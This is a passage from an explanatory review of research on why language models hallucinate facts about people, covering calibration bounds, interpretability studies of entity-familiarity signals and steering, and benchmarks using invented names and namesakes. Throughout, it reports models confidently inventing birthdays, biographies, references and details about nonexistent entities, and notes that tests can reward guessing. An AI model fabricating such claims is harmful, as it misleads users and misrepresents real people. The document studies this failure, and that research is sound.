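Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound with a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0), the bound depends only on the number of training examples about birthdays.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Error rate is at least | A calibrated method can achieve at most |
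|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With 300,000 examples or fewer, the bound falls below zero and is useless. The low figure for a million examples comes from the proof's generous allowance for chance, so it is no reason to expect fewer errors from a smaller training set.

The last column comes from a simple method that Kalai and colleagues describe. It memorises every birthday in the training data. For people whose birthdays are not in the data, it abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks a date at random. This method is perfectly calibrated in their sense, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher minimum error rate than theirs does.

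These error rates are averages over questions, weighted by how often each question occurs in the training data. A model with an average error rate of 18% could make no errors about Nobel laureates. For people the model has never seen, 364 of every 365 dates it gives would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues say that errors may be even more frequent if users ask different questions from those in the training data. That seems right for someone looking up an obscure acquaintance, but users who asked only about Einstein would see almost no errors.

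### From writing an answer to judging one

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues use the model to classify statements as valid or invalid. A pair of a name and a date is classified as valid if the model gives the date a probability above 1 in 364. Half of the test pairs are valid and come from the same source as the training data, and the other half combine a name with a random wrong date. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate on this classification test.

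If the model accepts a wrong date, it gives that date a probability above 1 in 364, so on average it will write the date in more than 1 of every 364 replies about that person. The test includes the same date at only half the rate of 1 in 364, because half of the test consists of valid pairs. Each wrong date the model accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to its error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging.

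The model can also reject a right answer by giving it a low probability. A calibrated model must still produce low-probability answers about as often as they occur in the source. For each person, at most two of these answers are valid (the right date and an abstention). Each has a probability of at most 1 in 364, so nearly every other low-probability answer the model produces must be false. The term 2/min|E| allows for the two valid answers.

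The model judges badly when it has not seen the person. Nothing in the training data depends on an unseen person's birthday, so we can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. A judge that accepts every date for this person is wrong about all the false pairs, one that rejects every date is wrong about all the true pairs, and any other rule also fails half the time on average. The error rate in judging is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Doubling this bound gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

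### Calibrated text and calibrated answers

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns the probability with which a model writes a piece of text, whereas a user wants to know the probability that an answer is right. The paper's title sounds paradoxical if calibration is taken to mean that confidence matches accuracy, because it is hard to see why a model calibrated in that sense would have to make things up.

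A model that has never seen a private citizen's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1 in 365 and is right with that probability, so the model is calibrated in both senses. But when it writes a reply, it has to pick one date. The sentence "She was born on 15 June" doesn't show that the model gave 364 other dates the same probability, so a reader will take it as a statement of fact.

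Abstaining would prevent these errors, but a pretrained model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text. An assistant that gives the right date for everyone in the training data and says "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors. By the definition above, its δ equals the missing mass, about 0.20 in the birthday example, because that is how often it abstains where the source would have given a date. Subtracting this δ lowers the bound to zero or below. The assistant is poorly calibrated as an imitation of its training text, even though its answers are perfectly calibrated, since every date it states with confidence is right.

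Kalai and colleagues likewise say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. A database of questions and answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it abstained from all other questions. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

Pretraining seems to produce calibrated answers as well as calibrated text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question many times, grouped the replies with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. By this measure, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, across several model families and sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's three different dates for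 Kalai's birthday would indicate low confidence by the same measure, although each date looked certain by itself.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training objective. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, it could reduce its training penalty by giving them less. To do so, it must be able to predict its answer before it starts writing. Calibration should therefore be worse when the model reasons step by step before answering, and in their tests it was. Post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies, also made calibration worse.

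OpenAI found a similar change in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala take this as a sign that post-training gives up some calibration to reduce hallucinations. The GPT-4 result is weak support for their theorem, as they partly acknowledge, because calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration of generated text.

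The bound therefore does not directly apply to the assistants people use. It explains a tendency that post-training has to remove. Kalai and colleagues argue that some of this tendency remains because tests reward guessing.

### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models predicted each item in a statement from the previous item alone. The statements were film records, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated another 10,000.

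As the share of singletons (facts seen only once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem's lower bound would have been roughly twice the observed rate. But miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

They then trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models trained on fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

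Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a small random part of the training data. In one experiment, with a singleton share of about 28%, they trained the smallest T5 model normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They suggest that repetition concentrates the model's probability on facts it has learned well, so it generates low-confidence statements less often.

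This supports the theorem's prediction that miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but that reduction would not help a user who asks about an obscure person. The hallucination rate came from biographies that the models wrote unprompted, so a model could improve by writing more often about people it had learned well. Miao and Kearns also measured how often the models correctly completed prompts, such as one that gave a name and asked for the birthday. This accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition, but it kept improving slowly in the run without repetition.

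The timing of the repetition also mattered. In GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely confirming the theory. The experimental paper's listed reviewers appear to be Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by people with no connection to the theorem would be valuable.

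### Why models invent references that appear many times

Invented book and article references are hard to explain by singletons alone. Kalai and Vempala expect few singletons among references, since publications are usually mentioned in several places, so the theorem gives little reason to expect errors. Yet *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites studies in which models invented between 18% and 95% of their references, depending on the model and how the researchers asked.

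In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Niimi then checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). It began to improve markedly at around 90 citations and levelled off near 1,200, where the model reproduced references almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers, and it had barely learned publication years.

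These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and 100 references, and the citation counts include citations made in the year or more after the model's training data ended. But the thresholds are so far above one that singletons cannot be the main cause of these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since the same weights have to store many other kinds of information.

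This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but it means the singleton rate may greatly understate how often a model is wrong about people. A birth date that appears in ten documents is not a singleton, but a model may still get it wrong. The low accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found for facts with around ten relevant documents also suggests this.

### Facts that a model can partly guess

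Birthdays suit the theorem because they are almost unpredictable, but many facts about people are related. A member of a town council probably lives in or near the town. Kalai and Vempala allow for some dependence between facts. For example, knowing what somebody had for lunch rules out every other lunch that day. But their guarantee weakens if some unseen statements are much more likely than others. In their example, a model that learns that a person eats the same lunch every day may hallucinate less.

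The newer bound is also weaker when there are fewer possible wrong answers. Its second term subtracts only half a percentage point when there are 364 wrong dates, but 10 points when there are 20 wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether somebody is married, the term exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results published after the training data ended. Models trained on a larger share of singletons produced more correct new answers.

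Their theory includes unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't confirm or rule out. A model that produces such statements will produce both true and false ones, in a ratio that depends on how plausible they are. If each has an even chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.

Their experiments did not involve people, but the same reasoning should apply to a biography of someone obscure. If a pretrained model writes that an unfamiliar surgeon went to medical school, it will almost always be right, even though that fact about the surgeon was not in its training data. But if it then gives the surgeon's birthday, the date will almost always be wrong.

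## Whether a model can tell that it does not know a name

An assistant can abstain on exactly the people missing from its training data only if it has some internal sign that a name is new to it. Researchers have found such signs in several models but disagree about how much the models use them.

A model can "know" somebody in three senses. The name may be familiar, which means that the model's internal activity differs from its activity on names it has never encountered. The model may hold facts about the person. It may also be able to report whether the name is familiar or whether it holds the facts, by abstaining or by answering a direct question about what it knows. A researcher's name might be familiar to a model that has not stored her birthday, and the model might still reply "yes" when asked whether it knows the date. Recognition, as NameRank measures it, requires more than familiarity.

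### Finding directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. A model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers (2,304 in the smallest Gemma 2 model), which it updates layer by layer. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list.

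A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and ‖a‖₀ is the number of directions with a nonzero weight. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second, scaled by λ, penalises the use of many directions. As a result, many directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a sentiment. The autoencoder doesn't label them, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to.

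Ferrando and colleagues first sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata by whether Gemma could recall facts about them. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

They then measured how often each direction was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A direction active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.65. To avoid directions that worked only for films or only for athletes, they ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded directions that were often active on random text.

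The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another, an unknown-entity direction, was active on "Michael Joordan", a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity directions were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This is reassuring because those songs are real, so the directions do not respond only to made-up names.

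A model may know an obscure researcher's name and one fact about them, but the study discarded such cases when sorting names. The directions therefore separate names the model clearly knows from names it clearly does not, and the study does not show how they behave for names it partly knows.

### What happens when researchers push on these directions

If a direction merely correlates with unfamiliar names, changing it should not affect the answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, or adding a multiple of the direction to the model's internal numbers while it runs. They steered at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question.

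Without any steering, the chat version of the smallest model abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention to nearly 100%. Removing that direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could produce it, reduced abstention sharply, while adding the known-entity direction reduced it only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

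The study's best-known results are two individual examples. Gemma declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player when the unknown-entity direction was added, and it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to answer about, when the known-entity direction was added. Both examples show that steering can reverse a reply, but the measured rates come from questions about unknown entities, so the rates are much better evidence that steering causes abstention than that it causes invention.

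The autoencoders had learned their directions from the base model, before post-training taught Gemma to abstain. The directions still affected the chat model, which suggests that post-training linked abstention to an existing signal. The signal may originally have helped with recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them fetch facts from the end of a name. These heads attended more to known names, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even when the name was known.

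### Abstention as the default in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features, which are similar to the autoencoder's directions, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others on a particular prompt. They then changed those features in the real model to test whether its reply changed as predicted.

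One test used the name Michael Batkin, which Claude did not know. When given plain text about him to continue, Claude wrote that he played pickleball. When a user asked which sport he played, Claude apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

In the traced circuit, the format of a conversation with a user alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. A name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity features, which suppress both groups, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

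This circuit also suggests how a familiar name can lead to an invented answer. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's co-authors, Claude said it could not confidently name one. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-entity features, which suppressed the default. Claude then had to produce a title and chose one from the right field. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, Claude abstained.

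Karpathy is not obscure. In NameRank, Li and Shi found that 31 of 36 models could state a specific fact about him. His case shows that the features can respond to a name even when the model lacks or cannot retrieve the requested fact. The same failure should be common for researchers in the middle of the popularity ranking, who are documented well enough for models to recognize their names but not to know many facts about them. A question about a private citizen whose name is new to the model might get a more honest reply, because nothing would suppress the default.

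That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of a few prompts to one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked often had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

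### Familiarity in newer models

More recent work finds signals of familiarity in other models, but a model can have such a signal and still never abstain. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) studied twelve models from four families: Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and the Polish families Bielik and PLLuM. The test set had 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 invented ones. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, scored each name before the model began its answer.

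In the largest model of each family, a real entity received a higher score than an invented one 86% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Spelling may account for part of this, because a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 79%.

The probe was less sensitive to how well known a real entity was. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, its scores barely rose with Wikipedia page views (correlations of at most 0.11), so a little-known Polish writer scored about the same as a famous one. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in the Polish model families. It was 0.28 in one PLLuM model, but 0.10 in the model its developers had started from before further training on Polish text. This suggests that training on more text about a country's people helps a model distinguish more finely between those it has learned about and those it has not.

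Three of the four largest models answered every question, including those about invented people. The fourth, Gemma 4, sometimes abstained, but not based on familiarity alone. It abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about real cities. Post-training had apparently made it cautious about people in particular.

Brzezinka could both raise and lower that caution in tests on 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Steering Gemma 4 towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" reduced abstention on the others from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Steering it by the same amount in random directions produced garbled text and no abstentions. This is better evidence than two individual examples, although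 the study tested the steering on the same athletes it had used to estimate the direction.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even wider gap between detecting an unfamiliar name and acting on it. They asked the smallest Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. A Llama model half its size declined to answer any of those questions.

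The researchers attribute Gemma's failure to abstain reliably to the angle between two directions. The direction that best distinguished invented from real things was about 83 degrees from the one that promoted words of refusal, so a strong signal along the first had little effect on the second. But the angle was similar in the Llama model, which abstained reliably, so it cannot explain the difference between the models. The perfect separation of invented from real things is also less impressive because names like Norlandia are obviously invented. Gemma declined only 13% of more plausible-sounding questions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora.

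### Do models use the signal that researchers found?

Steering shows how a model responds to an artificial change in its internal activity, which may be far larger than any change in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues added a signal about twice as large as the model's existing activity at that point. A signal that large could activate parts of the model that an unfamiliar name never would.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this objection on the same two features in the same Gemma model. They reproduced the original findings, including that steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then set the unknown-entity feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its natural range. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting the feature to the much higher value that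 steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

Another test used entities with two names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name. Copying the model's entire internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it.

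They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the value of a single feature between them. Gemma normally abstained 28 points more often on the unknown name in each pair. If a feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown name to the known one should make Gemma abstain, and copying it the other way should make Gemma answer. For comparison, they tested a broader direction, the average difference between Gemma's activity on known and unknown names.

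| Signal | Share of the difference produced on known names | Share removed on unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 | 5% | 20% |
| Broader direction, Gemma 2 | 27% | 61% |
| Broader direction, Llama 3.1 | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two published features had any effect distinguishable from zero, although moderate effects are still possible because there were only 148 pairs for Gemma. The broader directions had much larger effects, so familiarity probably influences abstention through activity spread over many features. In Llama, adding the signal nearly reproduced abstention, but removing it changed little. The model may hold the same information in several places, so that the others make up for the loss of one.

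These results weaken the claim that Ferrando and colleagues found the mechanism behind abstention, at least in the smallest Gemma 2 model. Che and Li also cite a replication in Qwen in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration. Nobody has run the same test on the Claude circuit, where the need for strong interventions raises a similar doubt. The doubt applies somewhat less to Brzezinka's result, because the steering that fully reversed Gemma 4's behaviour was roughly 13% to 39% as large as the model's existing activity, though it was applied at every token. Brzezinka accepts that this does not prove that the model's own familiarity signal affects whether it abstains.

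### Asking the model directly

A user cannot inspect a model's internal activity but can ask whether it knows somebody. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure that it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know, and steering changed this only a little.

Li and Shi tested frontier models more carefully, using 400 real entities from NameRank and 30 fictional ones. They formed 3,350 pairs and asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which entity in each pair the model knew more specific, verifiable facts about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither.

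The models almost never claimed to know a fictional entity. In 684 comparisons between a fictional entity and a real one that the model knew, the models favoured the fictional entity only once. When both entities were fictional, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time.

Li and Shi then turned each model's choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings rank players from the results of their games. Each model's ranking followed general fame, correlating at 0.53 to 0.61 with how widely the 36 models recognised each entity. Among the entities a model knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with the scores of its own earlier replies (−0.09 to 0.04). The three models' rankings agreed closely, at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that a model's report of what it knows reflects how well known a name is in general rather than what that model has stored.

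The near-zero correlation only weakly supports this conclusion. As Li and Shi point out, a model's own record is one scored reply per entity. A model might mention three facts about somebody in one reply and one fact in the next, and such noise pushes a correlation towards zero. The measure of fame averages the replies of 36 models, so it contains much less noise, which makes the comparison between 0.6 and zero uneven.

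More replies would not fully solve the problem, because the scores measured how much of a reference answer each reply covered. Some reference answers are full of specific details, while others are mostly standard information, which is easier to match. Li and Shi acknowledge that the scores do not soundly measure how deeply a model knows different entities. If so, even a model with perfect insight into its own knowledge could have produced a ranking unrelated to the scores.

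Their other results suggest that the models do have some insight into what they know. When a pair contained one entity that the model had known in its earlier replies and one that it had not, the models chose the known entity 63% to 74% of the time and the unknown one 9% to 14% of the time. They mostly answered "neither" in the rest.

The most informative pairs are those in which the unknown entity was the more famous one, because a model that only followed fame would choose it. The models chose it at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the entity it knew in 65% of these pairs and the other two models in 36%, and many of the other replies were "neither". There were only 109 such pairs across the three models. An entity also counted as unknown if the model had abstained on it earlier, so the result may partly show that a model's caution carries over between question formats. Even so, the result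 fits poorly with the idea that the models only follow fame.

### The claim that models know what they know

The idea that models can assess their own knowledge predates these experiments. Its best-known statement is the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues. According to Li and Shi, Kadavath and colleagues found that models' confidence in their answers was well calibrated across question sets as a whole, and Yin and colleagues found in 2023 that self-assessment gets worse near the limits of a model's knowledge.

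A model can be well calibrated over a whole set of questions and still have very poor judgement about obscure people. Suppose a test has 900 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure ones, and a model gives every answer with 90% confidence. If it gets every question about famous people right and every question about obscure people wrong, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, despite being 90% confident in 100 wrong answers.

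The research on familiarity supports a narrower claim than the 2022 paper's title. Models often carry information about whether a name is new to them, and the frontier models in Li and Shi's test could report this fairly well. It is harder to tell from internal activity whether a model has the fact a user wants. Brzezinka's probe ranked real entities above invented ones 93% of the time in the largest Bielik model. The figure fell to 76% when the probe had to distinguish real entities the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. Ferrando and colleagues reached a similar 73% with a different direction, which they chose because it distinguished right answers from wrong ones in an earlier Gemma model.

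Gemma 4 was the only one of the four largest models Brzezinka tested that abstained at all, but it still answered questions about 149 of the real people and cities. It was usually right about only 13 of them.

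## Namesakes, mistaken identity and invented people

Many people share a name, so a model that has learned a lot about one Elena Vasquez may answer confidently about another because the name is familiar.

People use the word "hallucination" for three different errors about identity. In mistaken identity, the model attributes true facts about one person to someone else with the same name. In fabrication, it makes false claims about the right person. In the case of an invented person, it writes a biography of somebody who does not exist.

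Suppose a user asks about Elena Vasquez, a pharmacist in Leeds. If the model credits her with a novel that another Elena Vasquez wrote, it has mistaken her identity. If it gives 2009 as the year she qualified, when she qualified in 2014, it has fabricated a date. If the user asks instead about Dr Elena Vasquez, an invented volcanologist who supposedly spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, any biography the model writes will describe someone who does not exist.

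Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found that language models reuse a few names when asked to make up an expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of 30 attempts. Making up a character on request is not an error, but people then publish these characters as real, as with the volcanologist who appears on a real website. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, they found 1,655 records that cite non-existent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, appearing on 77 of them. They point out that real people called Elena Vasquez certainly exist, but they found none with the stated job and employer.

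A model trained on such pages might treat the volcanologist as a documented person. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it happens, a familiar name will be weaker evidence that the person exists, and a web search may turn up only the same pages.

### True facts about the wrong person

Checking a biography one claim at a time can miss mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. One Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a different Dick Hanley, from American football.

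FActScore, a widely used measure of accuracy, splits a text into short claims and calculates

FActScore = claims that the source supports / all claims

The Hanley biography scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim about one Hanley or the other. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group and checks every claim against that page alone. This lowered the score of a biography that mixed three people called John Hemming from 100% to 71%. Across all the biographies, human annotators gave two open models scores 8% to 16% lower under D-FActScore.

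These are old models, and ChatGPT already did much better than the open ones. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found similar merging in *AmbigDocs*, where they gave models documents about several people with the same name and asked questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" Both studies supplied the documents. A model answering from memory has no page titles to keep namesakes apart, so it probably merges them at least as easily.

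The training data may also contain the mistake. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes a "Wang" who appeared to be the world's most prolific scientific author, with 11 papers a day, because a database had merged hundreds of people. A model that repeats such a record misinforms the user even though it reproduces its source accurately. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would not call this a hallucination, because they reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt.

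When a model confuses two people, it probably favours the better-known one, although the evidence is indirect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose a famous wrong answer over a less famous right one. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) examined a method for guessing a person's nationality by having a model recall famous people with the same name. The method labelled Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean, one of several errors that the study attributes to more famous namesakes. Because the method has the model recall namesakes, these errors do not show how often models confuse them unprompted.

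### What a role, a place or a date settles

Language models can distinguish namesakes well when the context describes both people. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether pairs of names from records of the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five of the pairs, two different people shared a name, such as Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the models got none of the 25 decisions on these pairs right. Given a description of each person drawn from historical sources, they got 24 right and abstained on one.

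Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly classified ten pairs of descriptions as different people without the names, but wrongly classified each pair as the same person when Chen and Zhang put the names back. A matching name can evidently outweigh dates and family ties that point to two different people.

A user who asks a chatbot about someone usually describes only that person, and the model has to compare the description with what it has learned about people with that name. If the user says the person is a pharmacist, a novelist with the same name becomes less likely, though some pharmacists write novels. Adding that she lives in Leeds helps to exclude a pharmacist in Texas, but not if the only page about the right woman dates from when she lived in York. A birth date could separate two pharmacists in Leeds, but only if the model has learned a birth date together with the other facts about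 at least one of them.

These details don't give the model any other information about her or prove that she exists, but they make a plausible answer easier to write.

### Wrong-person biographies in NameRank

Li and Shi describe each person in the question partly to distinguish namesakes, as in "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs" (partial differential equations). Their judge is allowed to use any background knowledge to reject a claim but must verify a claim before crediting it, so a polished biography of another Wei Zhang scores zero.

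This rule matters because fluent failures are common. Of roughly 128,000 replies in which a model did not abstain, 34% earned no credit. An automatic measure of text similarity could not reliably identify these failures. Their average similarity to the reference answer was 0.80, against 0.88 for replies that earned credit, and the two groups overlapped heavily. A fabricated biography of a computer scientist still resembles a true one if it names the right subfield. The measure performed worst on confident, wholly fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names, whom models also recognise less often.

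Li and Shi also invented people, after checking that web searches did not find their names. Ten fictional computer science professors scored 0.01 and six fictional olympiad medallists scored 0.00. A model scores zero whether it abstains on a fictional professor or writes a 150-word biography, so these low scores do not show that models rarely fabricate.

Some models abstained often, while others always produced a confident biography, even though every question included an instruction to reply "unknown" if the model did not recognise the name. A person whom only one of the 36 models recognised could have received 35 abstentions or 35 false biographies, a difference that may matter more to that person than the score.

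Nor does a NameRank score distinguish replies that described a namesake from replies that invented facts about the right person.

### Tests on things that do not exist

Invented items make fabrication easy to count, because any specific detail about them is false. *PhantomBench*, by Jung and Gonen, contains 62,411 invented items, of which about 36,900 are technical terms and 25,500 are named entities.

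Jung and Gonen made the terms by splicing words together and substituting words in real terms. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They made the entities by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase from the same category, such as "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" for a conference. They then searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded every item that appeared in it.

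The benchmark's entities are events, places and creative works, and it is not meant to include people. To protect privacy, Jung and Gonen filtered one of their sources to remove entries likely to refer to people.

They tested 21 models, six of them on the full set. The table gives the share of replies in which each of the six did not abstain, averaged over 17 categories.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
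|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% |

The paper's headline rate of 86.7% is for one small model, Gemma 3, and one kind of question, "What is it?" The average over all six models was 33% for that question and 16% for direct questions about existence.

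Models often fabricated more when a question assumed that the entity existed. GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, on its lowest reasoning setting wrongly accepted 5% of invented entities when asked whether they existed, but answered 80% of questions about where they were or took place. Llama 3.1, however, fabricated less when asked for a date or place than when asked about existence, perhaps because having to give an exact answer made it more cautious. To find out whether a model has heard of somebody, it is still better to ask that before asking where the person went to university.

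Abstaining did not always prevent false statements either. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them. A model could say it does not know the pharmacist and then invent something about her employer.

Bang and colleagues built a similar test. They made up 8,000 animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing parts of real names, and had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products. In a separate test, they asked questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, which shows whether a model avoids fabrication simply by abstaining on everything.

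| Model | Accepted invented items | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% |

The two Llama models resisted invented items partly because they abstained so readily. But Claude 3 Sonnet abstained on as many answerable questions as the largest Llama and still accepted five times as many invented items, so readiness to abstain does not fully explain the difference. Acceptance also depended on the type of item. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of the businesses, events and products.

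The best models now seem to do far better on at least some invented names. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. Frontier models gave moderately or extensively fabricated answers on at most 0.5% of prompts, while the weakest did so on about 65%. This fits Li and Shi's finding that three frontier models almost never claimed to know a fictional entity better than a real one.

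### From invented people to obscure ones

Jung and Gonen offer some evidence that invented items can stand in for obscure people, which would let researchers make as many test items as they like without collecting anyone's private details. They compared how often models abstained on invented items and on rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in their text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item, the two rates had a correlation of 0.755. For common items, which appeared at least 500 times, the correlation with invented ones was only 0.322.

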